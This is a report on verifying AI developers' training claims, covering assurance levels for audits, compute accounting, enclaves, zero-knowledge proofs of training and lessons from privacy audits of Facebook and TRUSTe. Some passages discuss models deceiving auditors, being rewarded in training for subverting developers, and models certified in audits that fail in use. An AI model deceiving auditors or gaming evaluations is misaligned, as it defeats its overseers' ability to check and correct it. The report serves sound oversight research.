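Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to assess training runs as well as finished models. Its proposal includes access to fine-tuning datasets, reinforcement-learning tasks, scoring rules and the model's attempts at those tasks. It is worrying if a model deceives an auditor in an artificial test, but worse if it was rewarded for doing the same during training. Developers' own checks can miss this. MINT Research quotes Anthropic's admission that its review for Claude Mythos Preview "did not catch every problematic environment in time to avoid training on it".

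### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which give auditors more access as the required confidence rises. They don't ask for training data in every audit.

| Level | Duration | Access to training data | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Written statements about training | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed training; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Available in January 2026 |
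| AAL-2, moderate | Months, at least | Subsets of the data; samples of training logs | Negligence; selective reporting of results; broken policies in the areas examined | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The training data | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself, or collusion | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
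| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Inspection of the data, with tamper-evident logs | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new evasion methods; unknown flaws in the cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain, and the dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

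For the example claim about filtering, an AAL-1 auditor can do little more than repeat what the developer says. An AAL-2 auditor can check part of the dataset but has to assume that the rest is similar. An AAL-3 auditor can search the whole dataset, and an AAL-4 auditor can also rule out most ways the developer could show them the wrong one.

The date for AAL-2 has passed, and nobody appears to have published an audit with that label. At least some outside testing was still much too short to qualify. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* records that SecureBio tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026.

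Access improved on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors would receive training and evaluation data where their work needs it. Apollo plans to put six people inside the company for four months. One claim it will assess is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo could hardly assess that claim without seeing some of the training data.

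This is close to AAL-2 in duration and access, but OpenAI keeps considerable control. It may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual-property reasons, according to The Geek's *OpenAI допустит независимых аудиторов к своим ИИ-моделям для проверки на саботаж*. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

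The forecast for AAL-2 therefore looks at least six months too early, if readiness means that someone has done such an audit. The forecast date for AAL-3 has not arrived, but a multiyear audit with white-box access to every model and all the training data seems unlikely to start by early 2027.

### Compute accounting

An auditor could search an entire dataset and still be wrong about the model, because the developer may also have trained it on other data. Compute accounting is a way to look for undisclosed training runs by comparing the computing power a company has with the work it reports.

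Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and the audit covers 90 days, which gives 216 million chip-hours. The developer's records attribute 150 million of these to declared training, 50 million to serving customers and 10 million to idle time and repairs. That leaves 6 million chip-hours, or 2.8%, unexplained.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the missing hours equal about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so that is enough to train a model with 500 billion weights on almost 3 trillion tokens. A gap small enough to look like a rounding error could therefore hide training on a large amount of unfiltered biology data.

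Brundage and colleagues consider compute accounting technically hard, and expect auditors at the lower levels to take the company's figures on trust. Compute accounting also wouldn't reveal whether a developer had swapped a filtered dataset for an unfiltered one of the same size, because training on either takes about as much computing power. Cryptographic methods are meant to solve this by tying a model to a particular dataset.

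### Looking at the data without taking a copy

The simplest compromise is to let the auditor draw a random sample from a list that the developer can no longer change. As with audit records, such a sample will probably miss anything rare, including hazardous documents. Suppose an auditor reads 3,000 random documents from a dataset of 22 billion and finds none that are hazardous. The formula for clean audit records gives an upper limit of about 0.1%, which still allows for almost 22 million hazardous documents.

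Sampling a smaller group works better. If auditors sampled 3,000 of the 2 million biology papers that a filter came close to removing, and found none hazardous, they could estimate that the group contains at most about 2,000 hazardous papers. The sample would not cover hazardous papers that the filter had confidently judged harmless.

Queries can cover the whole dataset. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors write tests using a mock version of the data, which they can access in full, and then submit the tests to run on the real data. The developer might return the number of matches and let the auditor read only a few. An auditor who runs the search on the developer's premises can also check that it covers the right files. For the filtering claim, a search would find documents that got through the filter and resemble what the auditor is looking for, but it could miss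 a dangerous method written in unusual terms or another language.

On site, the auditor can also test the filter with documents known to be hazardous. If the filter misses 20 out of 400, its miss rate is about 5%. If it removed 1 million truly hazardous documents from the dataset, about 53,000 probably got through. That estimate depends on the test documents being similar to the real ones, but it is more useful to an outsider than a statement that the filter ran.

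Companies considering a merger already use clean rooms and clean teams to examine each other's secrets. A clean room is an isolated place or computer system for examining confidential material. A clean team is a group of people who may see the material but take no part in decisions where they could exploit it. A certifier could send two biologists into a clean room to read the documents nearest the filter's threshold and report only how many they considered hazardous. The rest of the audit team and the public would have to trust their judgement. The practical details are unsettled. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage asks when companies should show auditors their training processes, and whether they should do so on site or on company laptops.

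A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that keeps data encrypted in memory and can prove which program it is running. In August 2026, AVERI, the nonprofit that Brundage leads, reported using one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the model's weights or showing Google the test questions. A similar arrangement could run an auditor's search over a closed dataset and release only the number of matches.

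The pilot had weaknesses that would matter in such a search. AVERI couldn't inspect all of Google's code, and Google's own services helped verify that the enclave was genuine. The test also ran on a single chip, but searching trillions of tokens would need many. According to the joint technical report, the extra computing was below 5%, and legal agreements and code review were the larger burden.

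If the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, which means counting the refusal against the company. But the auditor still wouldn't know what the documents contain. The developer might be hiding a failed filter or only a copyright problem, so it is usually fairer to withhold the certificate than to declare the claim false. Auditors may also hesitate to penalise a company they depend on. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and developers, with no uniform rules to protect the evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose that an outside body settle such disputes.

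### Objections to access

The most serious objection is that secrets will leak. Nobody could memorise trillions of tokens, but the proportions in which a company mixes its sources might fit on one page, and a competitor would pay well for them. An auditor looking for hazardous biology doesn't need to see those proportions. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. This argument is weaker for the hazardous documents themselves, which is a good reason to let very few people read them.

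Privacy law makes access harder but seldom rules it out. An auditor can run searches that return only counts, so that nobody reads personal details, but still needs a lawful ground for running them. Customer conversations are the hardest case, though an auditor checking a pretraining filter could often leave them out, as long as the certificate lists the exclusion. Export controls can also stop foreign nationals from seeing some material, which limits who can join the audit team.

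Cost is a weaker objection. Even the smallest company that the Illinois audit law covers could easily afford $1 million for an AAL-2 audit. The developer's engineers would also have to spend time on it, but the total cost would still be very small compared with that of training a frontier model.

Auditors could use software to read all of the training data, although critics are right that it is too large for people to read. A small classifier with 100 million weights needs about 200 million operations per token, or 4.4 × 10²¹ for 22 trillion tokens. At the chip speed assumed above, that takes about 3,000 chip-hours, or around $9,000 at $3 an hour. At a tenth of that efficiency, it would still cost less than $100,000. People could then read a sample of what the classifier flagged. The auditor should build its own classifier, because the developer's would miss any documents it had missed before.

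Another criticism is that access achieves little if companies can ignore the findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology makes this point in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). The article also reports that a bipartisan federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would embed outside evaluators in AI companies. Bogen is right that an auditor can't make a company retrain a model. A certifier can refuse to issue a certificate, but that matters only if customers, insurers or regulators ask for one.

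### Which claims need the data

Auditors need access to training data to certify claims about what it does or doesn't contain. One is the stronger form of the filtering claim, that few hazardous documents remained. Others are that a developer kept test questions or child abuse material out of training. Auditors also need access to certify Apollo's claim about incentives, because the evidence is in the training tasks and rewards.

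For the behaviour claim, training data only helps the auditor decide what to test. Researchers have begun comparing auditors with and without the data to study how much this improves an audit.

Checking the process claim mostly depends on records. A small sample of data can still expose a false record, for instance if the log lists a document as removed but the auditor finds it in the final dataset. Checking the identity claim doesn't require any training data.

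## The case for proving training claims without revealing the data

A developer that lets auditors search its training data has to trust them with its secrets, and the public then has to trust what they report. Cryptography could reduce the need for both. The developer would publish a fingerprint of its dataset before training, and later a mathematical proof that its model came from that dataset by a stated procedure, without letting anyone outside the company read the data.

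Companies usually pay the auditors who check them (Policharla 2024, *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*), which creates a conflict of interest. Anyone could check a proof of a training claim, and its validity wouldn't depend on who paid for it. A proof could also cover every document in the dataset, while people can read only a sample.

Proofs would be especially useful between governments that distrust each other. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that a treaty on frontier AI would need technical verification to be credible. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975 and has no verification regime, as a cautionary example.

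### How a developer commits to a dataset

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 32 bytes. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash.

Suppose a dataset has four documents, A, B, C and D. The developer hashes each of them to get a, b, c and d. It hashes a and b together to get p, and c and d together to get q. Finally, it hashes p and q together to get a single hash called the root, and publishes only the root.

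To prove later that C was in the dataset, the developer gives the auditor C, d and p. The auditor hashes C to get c, hashes c with d to get q, and hashes p with q. If the result matches the published root, C was in the dataset. The developer can't substitute another document, because it would have to find one with the same hash as C.

This structure is called a Merkle tree. Doubling the dataset adds only one hash to the proof, so proving that a document is in a dataset of 10 billion takes 34 hashes, or about a kilobyte.

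Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, say that a commitment must be binding, so that the developer can't change the data afterwards, and hiding, so that outsiders learn nothing about the data. A plain hash doesn't fully hide the data, because someone who guesses a document can hash it and compare the results. Developers can prevent this by adding a random number to each document before hashing it.

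Proving that a document is absent takes more work. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026), a master's thesis, considers a bank that suspects another company of training on its customer records. The protocol checks each training record against the bank's private records, which takes 4.5 milliseconds and produces 20 kilobytes of proof per record. At that rate, 10 billion documents would take one machine about 17 months and produce 200 terabytes of proofs, though many machines could share the work. A check based on hashes also finds only exact copies, so a certifier with a secret list of dangerous papers would miss one that the developer had reformatted.

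A commitment also doesn't show which data the developer used, because the developer could commit to a clean dataset and train on another. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a simple partial remedy. The developer lists its datasets, code and settings in a signed statement, which is attached to the hash of the finished model file. The signature proves who made the statement and which file it describes, but a dishonest developer can sign a false statement.

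### Proving that a model came from the data

A zero-knowledge proof of training is meant to let a developer prove a claim about how it trained a model without revealing the data. The developer commits to the dataset, the starting weights and the final weights, then proves that a stated training procedure produces those final weights from that dataset and those starting weights. A false claim has almost no chance of passing the check, and the checker learns only that the claim is true.

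Checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a developer claims that table C is the product of tables A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion smaller multiplications. The checker can instead pick a random list of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether:

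A(Br) = Cr

This test takes about 3 million multiplications. If any number in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. Proof systems for AI use more elaborate tests like it and hide the tables behind commitments.

The chips used for training round their results. In a common format with about seven digits of precision, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. The order of the additions matters, so a correct training step can fail the test. Most existing systems convert the model to whole numbers first, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed.

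### From compute monitoring to proofs

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed enforcing rules on large training runs by monitoring the chips. The chips would occasionally save snapshots of the model's weights, and the developer would have to show inspectors a training record that accounted for those snapshots. Shavit considered cryptographic proofs too inefficient for "long sequences of gradient updates on billion-parameter models" (quoted in Peigné-Lefebvre et al.).

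Early results supported this view. Policharla describes a 2023 system for proving the training of a logistic regression, a very simple statistical model. The proof took roughly 4,000 times as much computing as the training itself. In 2024, *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* introduced a protocol called ZkAudit. The developer commits to its dataset and weights and proves that training on the dataset produced the weights. An auditor can then ask questions, such as whether the dataset contains a copyrighted work, and get a proof with each answer. ZkAudit worked for image classifiers and recommendation systems, which are tiny compared with frontier models.

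The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains why proving training is much harder than proving a single answer from a finished model. Training takes a long time, often involves randomness, and requires far more computing, and each step depends on the one before. Kaizen, another system from 2024, needed 882 seconds to prove one training step for a model with 10 million weights. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take 2.8 years.

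Most of the newer systems save time by proving less:

- *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) covers only fine-tuning, but can enforce rules about the data. In a simulation, it proved that medical items made up no more than 5% of the data in each pass, and the auditor could check this in under 200 milliseconds.
- Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, tie a model to a dataset that an authority has signed, without proving every training step. The guarantee that the model learned from that dataset is statistical.
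- Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, don't prove training at all. Their method proves how well a committed model scores on questions that the auditor chooses afterwards.
- Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, replace most of the cryptography with spot checks. Their software records a fingerprint of the weights and data at every step and repeats about 1% of the steps to see whether the results match.

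The table includes VeriLoRA, which proves steps of a low-compute form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The ZkAudit and Kaizen figures come from Liang and colleagues, and the VeriLoRA figures come from Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

| System | Model | What it checks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | Image classifier, 3.5 million weights | Each training step | 328 seconds per step |
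| Kaizen | Image classifier, 10 million weights | Each training step | 882 seconds per step |
| VeriLoRA | Language model, 13 billion weights | Each step of limited fine-tuning | About 250 seconds per step |
| Training Witnesses | Language model, 2 billion weights | A sample of training steps, by repeating them | Up to 19% more training time |
| zkLLMPoT | Language model, 13 billion weights | The finished model's score | 131 seconds for 512 tokens |

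Training Witnesses is the closest of these to a practical check on pretraining, but it has a serious limitation for the example training claim. If a developer falsely claims to have left a document out, the method can catch this only if the verifier has the training data. It also assumes that the developer can't alter its disguised software, which is risky when the developer controls the computers.

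### A design for frontier training runs

The June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang is much more ambitious. It is for pretraining dense models, which use all their weights for every token, and works in five stages:

1. Before training, the developer publishes a combined hash of its dataset, its starting weights and a detailed description of one training step. The description itself stays secret. The auditor picks random documents from the committed dataset, and the developer proves that it ran one step on them as described.
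2. The developer makes training exactly repeatable. Chips normally add numbers in whatever order is fastest, so rounding can make two runs of the same step differ. The design fixes the order.
3. During training, software hashes six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step, and publishes the hashes in a chain that the developer can't later edit.
4. Devices belonging to the auditor hash the traffic on the network between the servers. Without them, the developer could invent a consistent record of a training run that never happened.
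5. The auditor picks random steps, and random numbers within them. The developer reloads the weights it saved, repeats the calculation and proves that the chosen numbers match both the published hashes and the secret description.

The random challenges make the design practical. If 1% of the numbers in a table were changed, checking 4,605 of them at random would miss the change with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, by the sampling formula auditors use for records. According to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, sampling reduces the computation needed to prove a training step by a factor of about 82,000 compared with checking every number.

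The developer can also commit in advance to limits, such as a maximum amount of computing power or a maximum share of documents that a public classifier may flag. Later proofs have to show that the run stayed within those limits.

The researchers estimate that all this would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Proving one complete step would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, so most challenges would cover only a small part of a step. They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or by mid-2029.

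Nobody has measured these figures at that scale. The researchers found that making training repeatable added an overhead of 1.6% to 8.2%, but they tested this on a model with 7 billion weights, using only eight chips. They only estimated the rest of the overhead and the speed of the proofs. An earlier assessment that they cite put the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs at about 500,000 times the computation needed for training, so their projections could be far off and still be an enormous improvement.

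The design doesn't yet cover:

- mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token;
- reinforcement learning;
- training spread over several data centres;
- traffic between chips inside the same server, which the auditor's network devices can't see.

Leaving out mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning is a major restriction, because several leading open models are mixtures of experts and developers increasingly rely on reinforcement learning. The researchers believe they can add both without starting over.

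They also list 13 open problems. The riskiest is that nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a language model's full training calculation in the arithmetic that chips actually use. Their first target is a model with a million weights, and they accept that they would have to redesign the protocol if that attempt failed. Another problem is that a large training run may contain 100 to 1,000 accidental hardware errors, and a dishonest developer could try to pass off deliberate changes as hardware errors.

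The design is also much better at catching large-scale cheating than small changes. If a developer trained on twice as much data as it declared, seven random checks of the inputs would have a 99% chance of revealing it. If it secretly swapped 100,000 hazardous documents into a training run of 10 billion documents, a 99% chance of detection would take about 460,000 checks. Input checks require relatively few resources, so this may be feasible, but a certifier checking a biology filter would need far more of them than one checking total computing power.

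### Secure enclaves and hardware attestation

Trusted hardware could prove what a computer did without the need for this mathematics. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip that has a secure enclave. When a program starts inside the enclave, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash with its key, a process called hardware attestation. An auditor who has reviewed the code can hash it too and compare the two hashes.

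To support the training claim, an enclave could read the committed raw dataset, run the filter, and sign a record containing the roots of the dataset before and after filtering. If the developer also trained the model inside enclaves, further records could connect the filtered dataset to the final weights.

Programs in an enclave run at close to normal speed, and rounding isn't a problem, but the certifier has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has broken the enclave. Namazi and colleagues note that enclaves are vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as timing or power use. A developer with physical control of the machines would have plenty of opportunity to try one. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues add that only a few companies make the chips, which is awkward for an international agreement, and that custom verification chips would take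 six to ten years.

The pilots so far have been small, and they tested finished models. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a pilot by OpenMined, a privacy-software organisation, with staff from AISI and Anthropic. They ran a biology test set on Nvidia H100 chips, using an open-source model as a stand-in for Anthropic's own. *Attestable Audits* (2025) reports a prototype that runs standard safety tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 and publishes the signed results.

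AVERI's August 2026 test of Gemini went further by using a company's proprietary model. Google DeepMind (2026) calls the method double-blind. The questions came from unpublished collections belonging to the industry group MLCommons and Singapore's AI safety institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The results are encouraging for confidential testing, but they provide little evidence about whether enclaves could protect a frontier training run. AVERI's test used a single chip, while Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384.

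### A perfect proof of an imperfect filter

Suppose the raw dataset contains 10 billion documents, of which 100,000 are hazardous, and the developer's filter removes 99% of the hazardous ones, leaving 1,000. A perfect proof could establish that the developer ran this filter on every document and trained only on what remained, but the model would still have trained on those 1,000 hazardous documents.

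The proof also wouldn't show whether the filtering procedure was good enough, only that the developer followed it. If the filter caught 90% of hazardous documents instead of 99%, 10,000 would remain, and the developer could produce an equally valid proof. Publishing the number of documents removed would hardly help, because filters also remove harmless ones. If the filter wrongly removed 0.1% of those, it would discard about 10 million, far more than the 9,000 additional hazardous documents that the better filter catches.

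The certifier would therefore still need to test the filter on known hazardous documents. An enclave could run this test without showing them to the developer. People would still have to choose the documents and decide how many misses to accept.

In the June 2026 design, the developer could also prove that a public classifier flags very few documents in a random sample. But the classifier would have to be independent of the developer's own filter.

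Hoeffding's inequality, the statistical bound the researchers suggest for this, is also poorly suited to rare documents. Using it to measure the hazardous share to within one in 100,000, with 95% confidence, would require a sample of about 15 billion documents, more than the dataset contains. The rule for clean samples requires only about 300,000, provided that the classifier flags none of them.

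Another gap comes before training starts. Balan and colleagues found in 2025 that existing methods couldn't fully verify how developers turn raw material into training data, and that nobody had built a chain of proofs from the raw data to the model's answers. The developer also chooses what goes into the "raw" dataset it commits to.

### Certified models that fail in use

Cryptographic certificates can also mislead people about a model's behaviour. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest developer could get a valid certificate for a model that performs well in the audit and badly afterwards. In one demonstration, a model certified at over 99% accuracy on the audit set scored below 30% on fresh samples of the same kind.

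The zero-knowledge proofs were secure, but most of the schemes certify a model's behaviour only on a fixed audit set. Luck and colleagues propose formal security requirements under which the guarantee must extend to new data of the same kind. They also provide a general template for audit protocols and prove that it meets those requirements.

Certifiers should insist on a guarantee like this before relying on a cryptographic certificate. It still wouldn't cover deliberate misuse.

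*Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) identifies another weakness. Training uses random numbers, for instance to set the order of the documents, and a developer that chooses them can bias the model while following every step correctly. The paper instead proposes proving that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one. This works only for relatively simple models with a well-defined optimum, which excludes neural networks. For a frontier model, the certifier could supply the random numbers after the developer has committed to its data.

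### When the four claims could become provable

Developers could already use commitments to support the process claim. Publishing a hash of each test report on the day it is finished would let an auditor confirm later that the report existed before the release and that nobody had edited it. But cryptography can't prove that the safety officer read the report or that the tests were any good.

The identity claim is probably next. The certifier would keep a commitment to the weights it tested, and the developer would prove that an answer came from those weights. *Sable* (2026) presents a proof system for this, but a proof for running 16,384 tokens through a model with 32 billion weights must cover about 600 billion numbers. The certifier could reduce the computing needed by requiring proofs for only a few answers, chosen at random after the developer has sent them. Enclaves need much less computing,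 so a limited service based on them seems possible in 2027.

Enclaves can already support part of the behaviour claim by showing that a particular model got a particular score on a secret test. Zero-knowledge proofs may eventually do the same without trusted hardware. Liang and colleagues report promising timings, but they added up measurements of separate parts, using artificial data, and did not run a complete proof on a real model. With either method, the certifier still has to choose a test that measures dangerous help with biology.

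The training claim will take longest to prove. An enclave could plausibly attest the filtering step within a few years, because filtering takes far less computing than training. Proof that the model was then trained only on the filtered data is unlikely before mid-2029, even if the 36-month estimate is right, and at first it would cover only the pretraining of dense models. Brundage and colleagues' hope of reaching their highest assurance level by late 2027 therefore looks optimistic. No proof system now in development would establish the stronger claim, that few hazardous documents remained, unless experts had also measured how many the filter misses.

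## What audits and certificates in data protection have shown

Until developers can prove training claims cryptographically, certificates will have to rely mostly on records, interviews and tests. Privacy auditors have used such evidence since the late 1990s. They judge how a company handles personal data without reading most of it, so their track record is the closest test of whether companies with evidence of good processes also behave well.

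The results so far are discouraging. An auditor approved Facebook's privacy controls for a period that included one of the best-known privacy scandals, and websites with a popular privacy seal were worse than websites without it. These failures happened partly because of how regulators and certifiers designed the checks, and AI certifiers could avoid the same design mistakes.

### Certification under the GDPR

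Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR set up an official certification system. A certificate covers particular processing operations, such as running a payroll or hosting customer records, rather than the whole company.

A national data protection authority must approve a scheme's criteria. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, can also approve criteria for the whole EU as a European Data Protection Seal. A certification body, or sometimes the authority itself, then checks applicants against the criteria. Certification bodies need accreditation from the data protection authority, the national accreditation body or both, and must renew it at least every five years.

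Applicants must give the certifier whatever information and access to their data processing it needs. According to Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, certifiers may have to assess hardware and software as well as written procedures. A certificate lasts for up to three years, with periodic monitoring, and the certifier must withdraw it if the company stops meeting the criteria.

Certification has a modest legal effect. A certificate is evidence of compliance, and regulators consider it when they set a fine, but the company remains fully responsible for what it does. Certification is voluntary and doesn't limit regulators' enforcement powers, as National Technology News notes in *EU expands GDPR certification to support global data transfers*. It can also help a company lawfully send personal data outside the EU. *EDPB Approves First European Data Protection Seals for GDPR Compliance* (Ravia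 and Hammer, 2026) describes two opinions from April 2026 that approved one scheme, Europrivacy, for both purposes.

Data protection certification has grown slowly. The GDPR has applied since May 2018, but *GDPR and Data Protection Act certifications* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, includes a map that lists only 13 schemes. One had not yet opened, and two cover the skills of data protection officers and the providers who train them. The map and the EDPB's public register both list schemes, so neither shows how many companies hold a certificate, which makes it hard to compare certified companies' conduct with that of other companies.

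### How a regulator's audit runs

Regulators also carry out audits themselves. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) publishes its audit method. It does most audits with the organisation's consent, but it can compel one by issuing an assessment notice.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and the organisation first agree on the scope of the audit, which might cover governance, security, staff training and the handling of people's requests for their data. The auditors read the policies, then interview staff and look at how procedures work in practice. They rank their recommendations by urgency and send the organisation a draft report so that it can correct factual errors. The ICO usually publishes a summary and may check later whether the organisation has acted on the recommendations.

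Each area gets one of four ratings:

- High assurance: the controls are delivering compliance, and little needs to improve.
- Reasonable assurance: there is some room for improvement.
- Limited assurance: there is considerable room for improvement.
- Very limited assurance: there is a substantial risk of non-compliance, and the organisation has to act immediately.

These labels are easy to confuse with the accountants' grades of assurance, which reflect how much the auditor checked. A limited rating from the ICO is a bad result for the organisation, however thorough the audit was. A certificate for an AI developer should report separately how well the company did and how thoroughly the certifier checked.

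### Facebook's clean opinion

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has often settled privacy cases by requiring the company to hire an outside assessor. Facebook agreed in 2011 to an assessment every two years. The FTC's head of consumer protection said that auditors would make sure that companies were "actually meeting the commitments laid out in their privacy policy" (quoted in Gray, 2018, *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*).

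Facebook chose the accounting firm PwC to assess its controls. In its third report, which covered the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that the controls were effective enough to provide "reasonable assurance" of protecting users' information. It based this opinion on questioning staff, observing procedures and inspecting evidence (PwC, 2017).

During those two years, Facebook already knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had improperly obtained its users' data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook's privacy practices found no problems* (2018). A psychology professor's quiz app, used by nearly 300,000 people, had also collected data about their friends, affecting as many as 87 million people. The public version of the PwC report doesn't make clear whether Facebook had told the assessors.

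The public learned about the opinion only after the scandal broke. EPIC (2018), a privacy group, requested the report under freedom-of-information law and received a redacted copy. More than half of the 54 pages were fully blacked out.

PwC's next report makes the opinion look much too generous, though one breach doesn't prove it wrong, because reasonable assurance leaves some risk of error. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes PwC's findings, sent to Facebook in June 2019, that the company had not properly authorised the developers who built products on its platform and had no appropriate procedure for handling privacy incidents. PwC couldn't complete the assessment, but wrote that it would otherwise have found the controls ineffective.

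The FTC similarly alleged that Facebook had generally not screened app developers before giving them access to vast amounts of data, and that how it enforced its rules often depended on whether it made money from the developer (FTC (2019)). These look like long-standing practices, which a thorough assessor could have found in 2017.

### Marking a company against its own criteria

Gray's explanation is that these "audits" were a much weaker kind of check than a real audit. Google and Facebook chose attestation engagements, so the assessors started from managers' statements and looked for supporting evidence. Management also selected the criteria. IAPP's *Can FTC consent orders police privacy* likewise distinguishes an audit, which applies predefined criteria, from an FTC assessment, which certifies compliance with a standard the company set for itself.

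Google's assessment covered seven points, including whether Google had a written privacy programme, employees working on it, a process for assessing risks, and contracts with third parties capable of protecting privacy. The assessor could support these points with evidence such as a published privacy policy, training for some staff and a form for managers to fill in when a problem arose. A company could satisfy all seven and still use personal data in ways its customers would strongly object to.

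In Gray's example, someone assessing a company's access controls might confirm that it has a strong password policy, whereas an auditor would try to create an account with a weak password and see whether the system refused it.

She also found major gaps in what the assessors appeared to have covered:

- They didn't seem to trace where personal data went inside and outside the company, so they couldn't tell whether any had gone astray.
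- They used one set of criteria for all of Google's products, from email to self-driving cars. The public version of the 2012 assessment was only 22 pages long.
- A later Google assessment left out compliance at Motorola for more than a year after Google bought it.
- The first Google assessment covered a period in which the FTC was investigating the company over its tracking of people who used the Safari browser. The public version doesn't mention the case.

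Gray had only redacted reports, so the assessors may have done some of this work and described it in passages she couldn't read. She had also moved from the FTC to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google. Still, her main criticism doesn't depend on the redacted passages, because the visible text of the Facebook assessment shows that management had developed "company-specific criteria".

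### A stricter assessment of the same company

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its revenue for the previous year, and to accept stricter assessments. The assessor had to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and could not rely primarily on managers' assertions. The FTC could approve or remove the assessor, and the order banned Facebook from misleading the assessor. Facebook also had to report incidents affecting 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering them.

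The consulting firm Protiviti took on the work and confirmed in its first report that it had not relied primarily on management's assertions. Insurance Journal (2023) reports that Protiviti found "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme in July 2021. Facebook's chief privacy officer, Protti (2021), was much more positive, writing in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* that the FTC agreement had already improved "virtually every aspect" of the company's approach.

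In 2023 the FTC proposed further restrictions, partly because of the assessor's findings. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions about the Proposed Changes to the 2020 Privacy Order*, the FTC alleged that the deficiencies posed substantial risks to the public. The company, by then called Meta, called the action baseless and said it had spent vast resources on its privacy programme.

The new rules probably contributed to the tougher findings, but PwC had already reversed its opinion under the old rules, while the FTC was investigating and Facebook was under heavy public criticism. An auditor may look harder once everyone expects it to find problems. An AI auditor should look that hard before an incident, which is easier if the terms of the audit require independent tests from the start.

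### TRUSTe's missing checks

The privacy seals that websites display are closer to ordinary certificates. TRUSTe ran the best-known scheme. Its seals signified that a site met certain privacy standards, and TRUSTe said on its website that it recertified companies every year. The FTC alleged in 2014 that TRUSTe had skipped this annual check more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. It also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients continue to describe it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

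TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle, less than $200 for each missed check. The final order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, also banned TRUSTe from misrepresenting its certification process and required it to keep records of its children's privacy work for ten years.

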